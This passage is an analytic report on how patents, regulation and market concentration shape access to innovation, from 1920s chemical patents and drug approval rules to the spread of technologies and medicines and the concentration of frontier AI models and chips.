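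American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena repeated the analysis using every patent that firms could have licensed, and the estimated effect was only slightly smaller. The war had also driven German competitors out of the market, which could have helped American inventors even without the licenses. But German inventors soon returned, and their US patents rose from 32 in 1919 to 353 in 1930. French inventors, who couldn't get the licenses, did not show a similar increase in patenting in the licensed fields.

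Baten, Bianchi and Moser used German patent records to test whether compulsory licensing discourages the people whose patents a government takes. They found 28% more invention in Germany in the fields where the United States had licensed patents. But the confiscation followed a world war, and German chemists had little reason to expect another confiscation. They might have behaved differently if governments had taken patents regularly. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, distinguishes whether a patent blocks later work from whether the prospect of getting one leads people to invent. Studies of patents that a government suddenly opened can answer only the first question.

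### Two studies of genes with opposite results

Around 2000, two groups raced to read the human genome. The Human Genome Project, which governments and charities funded, put its results in the public domain. A private company, Celera, used contracts to limit what others could do with the genes it read first, and businesses needed a license to sell products based on them. This control lasted two years at most, because each gene became free to use once the public project had read it too.

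*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, which makes this a small example of lock-in. Research tends to follow earlier research, so a gene that scientists neglected for two years may have continued to attract less attention.

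The main doubt is whether Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, a summary of the research, explains that the two groups used different methods, so each sequenced some genes before the other. Which group sequenced a gene first was therefore partly accidental, but it was not randomized.

Patents on genes seem to have had no such effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, first found that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so directly comparing the two groups would not show what the patents did. If scientists publish ten papers a year on one gene and five on another, a patent on the first could stop three papers a year and that gene would still have more papers, seven against five.

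Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in refused ones. They also used differences between patent examiners, some of whom approve far more applications than others. If examiners are assigned without regard to a gene's value, a lenient examiner makes a patent more likely for reasons unrelated to that value. Ouellette (2015) highly recommends this method in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. With both methods, Sampat and Williams found that patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or products.

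Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) points out that Sampat and Williams measured later innovations directly, whereas most earlier work measured intermediate steps such as citations. But an average over thousands of genes can hide serious harm in a few cases. Myriad Genetics owned patents on two genes linked to breast cancer and used them to stop other American laboratories from selling tests, which made it harder for patients to get a second opinion, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2013.

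### Patents that judges struck down

The US appeals court that hears patent cases assigns judges at random, and some are more willing than others to cancel patents, so which challenged patents survive depends partly on chance. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) found that losing protection raised citations to a patent by 50% on average.

Patents blocked later work in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or machinery. This effect came entirely from patents that large companies had owned, and small companies were the ones that began building on them.

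Few patents reach an appeals court. Owners and challengers pay for years of litigation only when a patent is valuable and blocks someone else, so the typical patent probably blocks much less. Watzinger and colleagues suggest this as one reason the effect was so much larger than the 17% they found for Bell.

### Why the results differ

Celera and the owners of gene patents restricted the same kind of knowledge in different ways. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, and the patent's owner then has to notice when someone uses it and decide whether to sue. Many university scientists never check whether a gene is patented. A company that wanted to build a product on Celera's data had to reach an agreement with Celera first, and some may have picked another gene instead. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

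Bargaining can explain much of the rest. If a patent owner and another company can agree on a price, the other company pays and the work continues. A drug usually depends on a few patents with known owners, so an agreement is fairly easy. An electronic device may use hundreds of patents, and large companies often trade rights to each other's. Small companies can't join these trades, which fits the finding that they gained most when courts struck down large companies' patents and when Bell had to open its patents to others.

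The two results for chemistry come from very different circumstances. Licensing helped American chemists in the 1920s, but striking down chemical patents had no effect in recent decades. In 1919 American firms were far behind, and a license let them start making a product and learn from their mistakes. A modern chemical company usually has that know-how already and can negotiate for a patent, so a court ruling that cancels the patent saves the company money but may not change what it can invent.

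### Privacy rules and the web

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law made it more expensive and legally riskier for companies to handle personal data. This affected web technology vendors, whose tools websites use to show advertisements, measure their audiences or load content.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which web technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Because websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

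A standard way to measure concentration is to square each company's market share and add up the results. Five vendors with 20% each give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one of them grows to 36.5% and the others shrink to just under 16% each, the total rises by 17%, to about 0.234. In this example, a 17% increase reflects a change from five equal vendors to a market with a clear leader.

The law still did much of what it was meant to do, because websites shared less personal data with other companies. It is unclear how much of the concentration came from the cost of compliance. In a 2020 presentation of their research, Johnson and colleagues say possible reasons include economies of scale and larger compliance budgets, but also that websites may prefer large vendors because their products are better. Only the first two reasons resemble the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a website that has to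 drop one of two vendors may keep the better one whatever the law costs either of them.

The main doubt is how long the effect lasted. *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, an article in the trade publication AdExchanger, stressed that the harm to competition was short-term. Johnson and colleagues found that the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Some websites may have panicked and cut vendors, then brought them back when few fines followed. If so, the lasting effect of a privacy rule could depend on how strictly regulators enforce it.

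The same law may have had a much larger effect on phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. They estimate, using a model of the market, that the law will reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run. That estimate doesn't include the value of privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that the remaining apps became less intrusive.

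This study has a weaker comparison than the others. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that it had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps the law had removed, since other changes in the app store could explain many of the departures. The law applied to any app with European users, so it is hard to find a similar group of apps that it didn't cover. The study also counts all apps equally, whether they are abandoned flashlight apps or popular maps. The fall in new apps is more worrying for access than the removals, because it's impossible to know which of the missing apps people would have wanted.

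### Drug approval and small companies

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. They already had to show that it was safe. The number of new drugs then fell sharply. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) examined which companies the rules had hurt by comparing American drug companies with British ones, which worked on similar science under different rules.

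According to Thomas, small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in the number of new drugs they got from their research. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than the rules cost them. This resembles the example of the three companies facing a fixed compliance cost, except that the rules made research less productive as well as more expensive.

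Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also tightened its drug rules after thalidomide, although by less. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, an earlier paper by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists five competing explanations for the decline in new American drugs and describes considerable controversy over them. If easy discoveries were running out, for example, small companies might have struggled under any rules.

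An advantage for large companies doesn't prove regulatory capture either. An official who has reviewed twenty drugs from one company knows how reliable its data are, and may need less time to approve the next one. A newcomer doesn't get this benefit, even if the official treats everyone fairly.

### When the pioneer waits longest

Regulation can also work against the company that goes first. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk medical device with the companies that followed. Pioneers waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

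This seems to be because regulators didn't yet know how to judge the new product. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell once the regulator had published clear guidelines for that type of device. The pioneer in effect bore the delay while the regulator learned, and later companies benefited. Earlier studies had found that the first drug of its kind was approved faster than later ones. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, says drugs are much more alike than devices and have decades of regulation behind them.

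Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, probably because they couldn't afford the wait, so slow approval of pioneers doesn't necessarily help small companies. Companies also weren't randomly assigned to be pioneers or followers, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their approval times.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when US regulators loosened the rules for some types of medical device. More companies entered, small and inexperienced ones developed more and better technologies, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase. For mature devices they declined, perhaps because companies still had to meet safety standards and could still be sued. However, regulators chose which devices to deregulate, and presumably chose ones they considered fairly safe. The result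 therefore supports relaxing rules on well-understood devices, but gives little support for relaxing them on new ones.

Testing can also make a product more useful to the people who get it. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the medical device market in the United States with the one in the EU, where companies could sell devices after less testing. American testing delayed new devices but gave doctors valuable information about which ones worked, and patients don't gain much from early access to a device that doesn't work. In the paper's model, American requirements were about as strict as they should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing. This result depends on how the model values delay and information.

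### From patents and drugs to AI

Opening a technology helped newcomers most when they mainly lacked permission to use it. Inventors in the 1950s could buy the parts they needed and sell to customers whom Bell didn't control. American chemists lacked the skills, so they took most of a decade to benefit even though they had customers. Bell's competitors in telephone equipment knew how to make the products but had no one to sell them to. Rules increased concentration when large companies could spread the cost of complying over more sales, or when buyers and officials trusted them more. More of the burden fell on pioneers when regulators had to learn about a new product and could apply what they learned to the next one.

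The closest AI equivalent of the Bell decree would be requiring a developer to release a model's weights. This could take effect much faster than freeing patents did, because anyone with enough chips can run downloaded weights right away, while a patent describes an invention that somebody still has to learn to build. But the benefit could be briefer. The matched Bell patents had about four years of protection left when they became free, and inventors could keep using the knowledge after that. A released model might be well behind the frontier within a year, and its users couldn't build the next one without the chips and training methods.

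These studies also provide little evidence about danger. The patent studies count later inventions and didn't need to account for malicious use of a transistor or a blue dye. Rogers did measure injuries from medical devices, but a faulty device harms the patients who use it, while a misused AI model could harm people who never chose to use it. If that risk is large, a rule could be worthwhile even if it reduced the number of AI companies as severely as the 1962 rules hurt small drugmakers.

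The size of any effect on AI companies would depend on details that differ from the older rules. European privacy law applied to small websites as well as to Google, but a government could limit an AI licensing rule to developers that spend enormous sums on training. Small companies would then avoid the direct cost, although licensing might still delay the models they rent from large developers. An AI regulator would have little experience at first, like the officials who reviewed new types of medical device, so the leading developers could face the longest delays. Whether those delays helped their competitors would depend partly on whether the regulator published what it had learned.

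## How long latecomers waited: data on the spread of technologies, medicines and vaccines

Economists have estimated how long most of the world waited for steamships, telephones, computers and many other inventions over two centuries. Their estimates show the typical wait, whereas natural experiments can isolate one cause of delay in one industry. Researchers have also tracked new medicines and vaccines, where delays can be fatal and it is easier to identify who controlled the supply.

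### Estimating when a technology arrived

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Few countries recorded the arrival of their first telephone or truck, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from later statistics. The use of a technology grows very quickly when it is new to a country, and then the growth slows. Without the corrections for income, their equation is

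log *m* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*),

where *m* is the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, and *T* is the year it arrived. The last term adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the yearly growth rate. If *c* is 1, it adds about 20% a year five years after arrival, 10% after ten years and 2% after fifty. So if use in 1950 was growing by 10 percentage points more than the long-run trend, the technology probably arrived around 1940. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the arrival year that best fit the data for each other country.

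A 2008 draft of the paper, which put the average lag at 47 years, applies this method to merchant ships with steam engines or motors. Comin and Hobijn take a 1788 patent as the starting point and estimate that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. The data count only a country's own merchant fleet, so the Nigerian date leaves out the British steamships that had served Nigerian ports since the 1850s. Nigerian traders could send goods by steamship a century before the estimated arrival, although foreign companies decided the terms.

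The method gave usable dates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. For most of the others, it gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of these failures were in African countries where civil war or the end of colonial rule had disrupted the usual pattern of growth, so the average may leave out some of the longest waits.

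Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to arrive. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or the postwar growth in trade.

Some places that waited a long time for older technologies caught up on newer ones. Japan got steamships about as late as Latin America did, but adopted twentieth-century inventions about as quickly as the United States. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often waited longer than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but got newer ones sooner than Latin America.

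### When a technology arrives but few people use it

Suppose a hospital in the capital of a country of 20 million people buys the country's first MRI scanner. The adoption lag ends that day, even though hardly anyone in the country has access to a scan. At ten scans a day, the hospital can scan about one person in 5,500 each year. The United States does roughly one scan a year for every ten people.

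Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017; journal version 2018), measured arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared each country's use of a technology with the average in Western countries, which they defined to include Japan. They adjusted for income by assuming that a country with half the income would use half as much. A figure of 50% therefore means that a country uses roughly half as much as a Western country would at the same income, so the actual gap between rich and poor countries is wider. The table shows some of their results, with logarithmic estimates of use converted to percentages. The averages cover all countries with usable estimates, including Western ones.

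| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags fell faster outside the West than within it, so the difference in arrival times shrank, but the gap in use grew. Among non-Western countries, use relative to the West was about 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented. The decline was uneven, since the gap is wider for cars than for the internet. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fit the data better than a single drop beginning with technologies from around 1860. The gap still grew when they allowed demand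 for technology to rise faster than income.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the 2026 report of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extends these estimates to newer technologies. It puts the average lag at 41 years for 31 technologies, and use in developing countries at about 53% of the level in advanced ones. It also finds that the gap was closing for mobile networks launched since 1990. Fourth-generation (4G) networks took only two years to arrive on average, and developing countries' adjusted use was 135% of the level in advanced countries.

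But the mobile network figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, even people who don't own a phone or can't afford data. They therefore measure availability more than use, and are weak evidence that the old pattern has ended. Counts of AI users by country can mislead in a similar way if they treat someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. The same working paper found long lags for some recent technologies that need expensive equipment, including 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. Those lags start from early prototypes, though, and for decades hardly anyone in rich countries used these technologies either.

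### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and levels of use into a model of economic growth to see how much of this change it could reproduce. The income ratio grew 2.95-fold in the model, compared with 3.9-fold in their historical data. They therefore attribute about 75% of the divergence to differences in how technologies spread.

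Late arrival accounted for half of the divergence in incomes that the model produced in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, faster arrival alone would have brought incomes closer together, but the growing gap in use outweighed that effect. If relative use had stayed at its preindustrial level, the model's income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

The 75% figure depends on treating 25 technologies as representative of everything invented in two centuries, and on a model that estimates income from technology use. Weak schools or bad government could reduce both use and income. Even so, the results suggest that a country can receive each new technology sooner than the last and still fall further behind.

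### Patents, price controls and new drugs

Drug companies decide country by country whether to sell a new medicine. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) traced 642 drugs that first went on sale between 1983 and 2002, in up to 76 countries. They counted a drug as launched in a country when any version of it, including a copy, appeared there. Lovastatin, a best-selling cholesterol drug, reached Egypt twelve years after its American approval. Such delays were common, and 39% of the drugs reached ten countries or fewer during the period.

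Cockburn and colleagues found that patents made these waits shorter. In each country, whoever launches a drug first has to pay to get local approval, set up distribution and inform doctors.

For example, suppose a launch costs $5 million. A company with ten years of protection and a profit of $1 million a year can recover the money. But if competitors can copy the drug after one year and push the profit down to $200,000 a year, the company earns only $2.8 million in ten years, so it has no reason to launch the drug. A competitor facing the same costs may have no reason to go first either.

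Cockburn and colleagues used their results to estimate how long a quarter of new drugs would take to go on sale under different policies. Here, "long patents" are patents on the drug itself that last at least 18 years from the application.

| Policy | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| No patents or price controls | 8.85 years | 2.60 years |
| Long patents, no price controls | 6.09 years | 1.79 years |
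| Price controls, no patents | 11.38 years | 3.35 years |

These estimates could be misleading if governments that adopt strong patents also differ in other ways. When Cockburn and colleagues tried to correct for this, the estimated effects kept the same direction but became much larger. In low-income countries, long patents shortened the wait to 2.72 years, and price controls lengthened it to 19.77 years.

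Patents on manufacturing methods also sped up launches. India used this weaker protection until 2005, which let local companies sell the same drug if they made it differently. In the first set of estimates, short patents of this kind cut the wait in low-income countries to 6.61 years, almost as much as long patents on the drugs themselves did. But only a few countries had such a system, and India's large market and skilled drug industry may explain part of the result.

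A launch also doesn't mean that most patients can get the drug. Companies launched drugs sooner in countries with more unequal incomes, probably because at least some people there were rich enough to pay. The launch data don't include prices or the number of people treated. Cockburn and colleagues cite other research that found only modest price increases from patents, including a rise of 3% to 6% in India. These are averages over many drugs, and a high price can matter much more for a drug that people need to stay alive.

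### HIV drugs

By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive. In 2000 the combination cost about $10,000 per patient a year. Almost no one could afford that in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with HIV lived. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it to the charity Doctors Without Borders for $350 per patient a year. Cipla could make the drugs legally because India didn't yet grant patents on drug molecules.

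Other countries could import such copies only if their own laws allowed it. Drug companies had sued South Africa over a law intended to lower medicine prices, but dropped the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests. That November, World Trade Organization members agreed in the Doha Declaration that international patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They also confirmed that governments could use compulsory licensing, which countries including Thailand and Brazil later did for HIV drugs.

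Drug companies also began to license their patents voluntarily. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates with patent owners and then lets generic manufacturers supply an agreed list of countries. In 2014 it obtained a license for dolutegravir, less than a year after American regulators approved the drug. By 2023 a three-drug combination that included dolutegravir cost less than $45 a year, under 0.5% of the price of treatment in 2000.

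Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, has moved faster still. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women and girls who received it became infected. Its maker, Gilead, licensed six generic manufacturers in October 2024 to supply 120 mostly poorer countries, months before the United States approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. The American list price was $28,218 a year. In September 2025, manufacturers and funders announced that generic versions would cost about $40 a year from 2027.

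Gilead agreed to supply up to two million people over three years through international programs, at no profit, until generic versions became available. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025. But Gilead decides which countries its licenses cover, and it left out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, all of which had hosted trials of the drug. Patients in these middle-income countries may have to wait longer than patients in much poorer ones.

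The HIV case is compatible with the finding that patents speed up launches. HIV drugs had tens of millions of potential patients, a few large donors to pay for them, and Indian manufacturers that could produce them cheaply. A medicine for a rarer disease may have none of these, and then companies might not launch it even if they are all free to copy it.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2021

Covid-19 vaccine doses were scarce at first. By mid-November 2020, governments had ordered about 7.5 billion. Rich countries, with about 14% of the world's people, had ordered just over half of these. Their early payments helped companies build factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so the orders probably increased the total supply as well as determining who got doses first.

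Governments also limited exports. The European Union began requiring permits for vaccine exports in January 2021, and in March Italy refused one for 250,000 doses bound for Australia. As infections rose in India that spring, the country halted most of its exports. This seriously disrupted COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing program, because its largest early supplier was the Serum Institute of India. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021, but it didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022.

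*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by December 8, 2021, a year after vaccinations began, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries. COVAX aimed to cover 20% of people in the poorer countries it supported by the end of 2021, but 41 of those countries were still below that level. Across the world, 96 countries and territories were below the World Health Organization's 40% target.

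Watson and colleagues modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year, and that another 156,900 people would have survived if every country had reached the COVAX target, or 599,300 if every country had reached the 40% target. About 200,000 of those 599,300 people were in low-income countries, where vaccines had saved about 180,000.

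These figures assume that supplying the missing doses would not have reduced what other countries received. In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) instead held the total supply fixed and divided it among 152 countries so that each could vaccinate the same share of its people. They estimated that this would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones, assuming that people and governments behaved as they actually did.

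In the model, the benefit would have been much larger if high-income countries had relaxed their restrictions more slowly, with 84 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide through the end of 2021 instead of 133. Part of this gain comes from the assumption that fewer infections produce fewer dangerous variants. So few people catch the virus in this scenario that the Delta variant never appears, which is very hard to verify. The benefits were much smaller if rich countries offered vaccines to everyone over 40 before sharing them, because by then the virus had already spread widely in many poor countries.

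Both studies had to guess how an epidemic would have developed under different conditions. Watson and colleagues assumed that the underlying rate of transmission would have followed the same path with more vaccine or with none. They also relied on estimates of excess deaths, those above the normal number, because many poor countries don't register all deaths. Moore and colleagues considered only the supply of vaccine, so their figure of 1.3 million deaths includes some that sharing might not have prevented, because people refused the vaccine or clinics couldn't deliver it.

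### Gatekeepers, poverty and missing skills

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order in their adoption of different technologies. If gatekeepers had caused the long waits, the different companies and governments that controlled telephones, tractors and steel furnaces would each have had to decide separately to exclude the same countries, which seems unlikely.

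In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on a country's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and its adoption of earlier technologies. This also suggests causes within countries, but it doesn't rule out gatekeepers. A colonial power could hold back many technologies in the same place, and a poor country may have little bargaining power with any supplier. A government that blocks imports is itself a gatekeeper, even though its decision appears in the statistics as a lack of openness.

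Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged. Their measure combines every influence specific to a technology and a country, such as a shortage of roads for cars, a lack of credit, or an interest group that gets the government to restrict a competing technology. We can't tell from it how much each of these contributed.

The drug launch data are somewhat more informative because they include each country's patent laws and price controls. Even without either, the estimated wait in low-income countries is about six years longer than in high-income ones. Exclusive legal rights can't explain that difference, since anyone could have sold the drugs. Small markets and low incomes are more likely causes, although a company could still have kept its manufacturing methods secret.

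The best evidence comes from cases where one obstacle disappeared while others remained. Cipla's offer cut the price of HIV treatment by more than 95%, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving it. Even Cipla's price of $350 a year was many times what most African governments spent on health care per person. Treatment expanded quickly after new international programs, above all the Global Fund and the American program PEPFAR, began paying for drugs and clinics. By the end of 2024, about 31.6 million people worldwide were on treatment. The original price was a barrier, but lowering it would have helped far fewer people without the donors' money.

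Covid-19 vaccines followed a similar sequence. In early 2021, many poor countries could not get enough doses at any price they could afford. During 2022, COVAX had more doses than countries wanted, but at the end of that year only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had received one. Weak health systems and doubts about the vaccines had become the main obstacles. The earlier shortage may also have contributed, because many people had already had the disease when the doses arrived and saw less reason to get vaccinated.

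The historical data also probably understate how much gatekeepers mattered. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data for both rich and poor countries, which favors those that eventually spread. Nuclear weapons would not qualify, and neither would an industrial process that one company kept secret until it became obsolete. The average lag of about 40 years describes technologies that most countries eventually got, so we can't use it to estimate how often leaders kept a technology to themselves.

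## How concentrated frontier AI is and how fast others catch up

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a new technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Customers use AI models over the internet, so a new model can go on sale in most of the world on the day it comes out. Its arrival date is therefore a poor measure of who has access. Better measures are the number of companies that supply the best models and their inputs, and the time others take to match them.

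### Chipmaking machines, chips and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. These chips need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

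Buyers have more choice among chip designers. Nvidia is the best known, but Google develops its own AI chips, TPUs, with Broadcom. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. But TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and TPUs, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could cut off both. Likewise, a customer may choose among several models that all run on one company's chips or cloud, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

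### Data centers and training costs

The world's largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has about 7% as much computing capacity. Two data centers are weak evidence of how the countries compare overall. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere compared more sites, but these held only about 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the capacity they identified, and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total identified capacity.

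Staying at the frontier has become very expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests, so a newcomer would need less than these totals to train its first model.

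Matching an earlier model's ability can cost far less than training the original did. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, at a cost of about $490 million. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, or 1.2% as many, which would cost about $6 million at the same price per operation.

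Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and the $6 million figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Moonshot could also learn from others' earlier work. Still, the comparison is a good example of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. Moonshot remained behind the frontier, which had advanced by then.

### How many developers are at the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows selected models from its data as of May 2026.

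| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | Yes |

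The top four developers were all American, and their scores were so close that the uncertainty in the index could change their order. Moonshot was about eight points behind OpenAI. Someone who needed the best model for general use therefore had perhaps four suppliers, and several more if they could accept a slightly weaker model, including companies in China.

The order also changes quickly. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that leaderboard. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores on the Epoch index.

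### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are the best test of how long developers control a capability, because anyone with the hardware can run them without the developer's permission. Epoch AI measured how far these models lagged behind the world's best model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better.

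They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results to decide whether a closed model was clearly better than an open one. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, they counted it as caught up. Suppose that on May 10 the best open model beats a closed model from December in 8% of the recalculations, but beats a stronger one released on January 10 in only 2%. The open model has caught up with the frontier as it stood just before January 10, so its lag is four months.

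The lag also averaged four months over the whole period. But the 5% test is easy to pass, and the average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models don't seem to have been closing the gap.

Open models probably lag closed ones by more than public tests show. Developers can train a model on the kinds of questions in those tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best work, so outsiders can't measure the full lag.

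The lag of open models also varies by task. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

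When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by then.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

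A capability can also become widely available because its price falls, even if the model remains closed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If a task costs $1,000 today, its cost after *t* years at that rate is

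*C* = $1,000 / 13ᵗ,

which comes to about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

In one of their examples, an OpenAI model reached a score of 75% on a set of difficult science questions in January 2025, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent. (The 75% is adjusted for guessing on a multiple-choice test, so it means that about 81% of the answers were right.)

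Costs fall fastest when a capability is new, dropping 66% a quarter at first (equivalent to 75-fold a year) but only 32% a quarter two years later. The rate also depends on the task, from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics.

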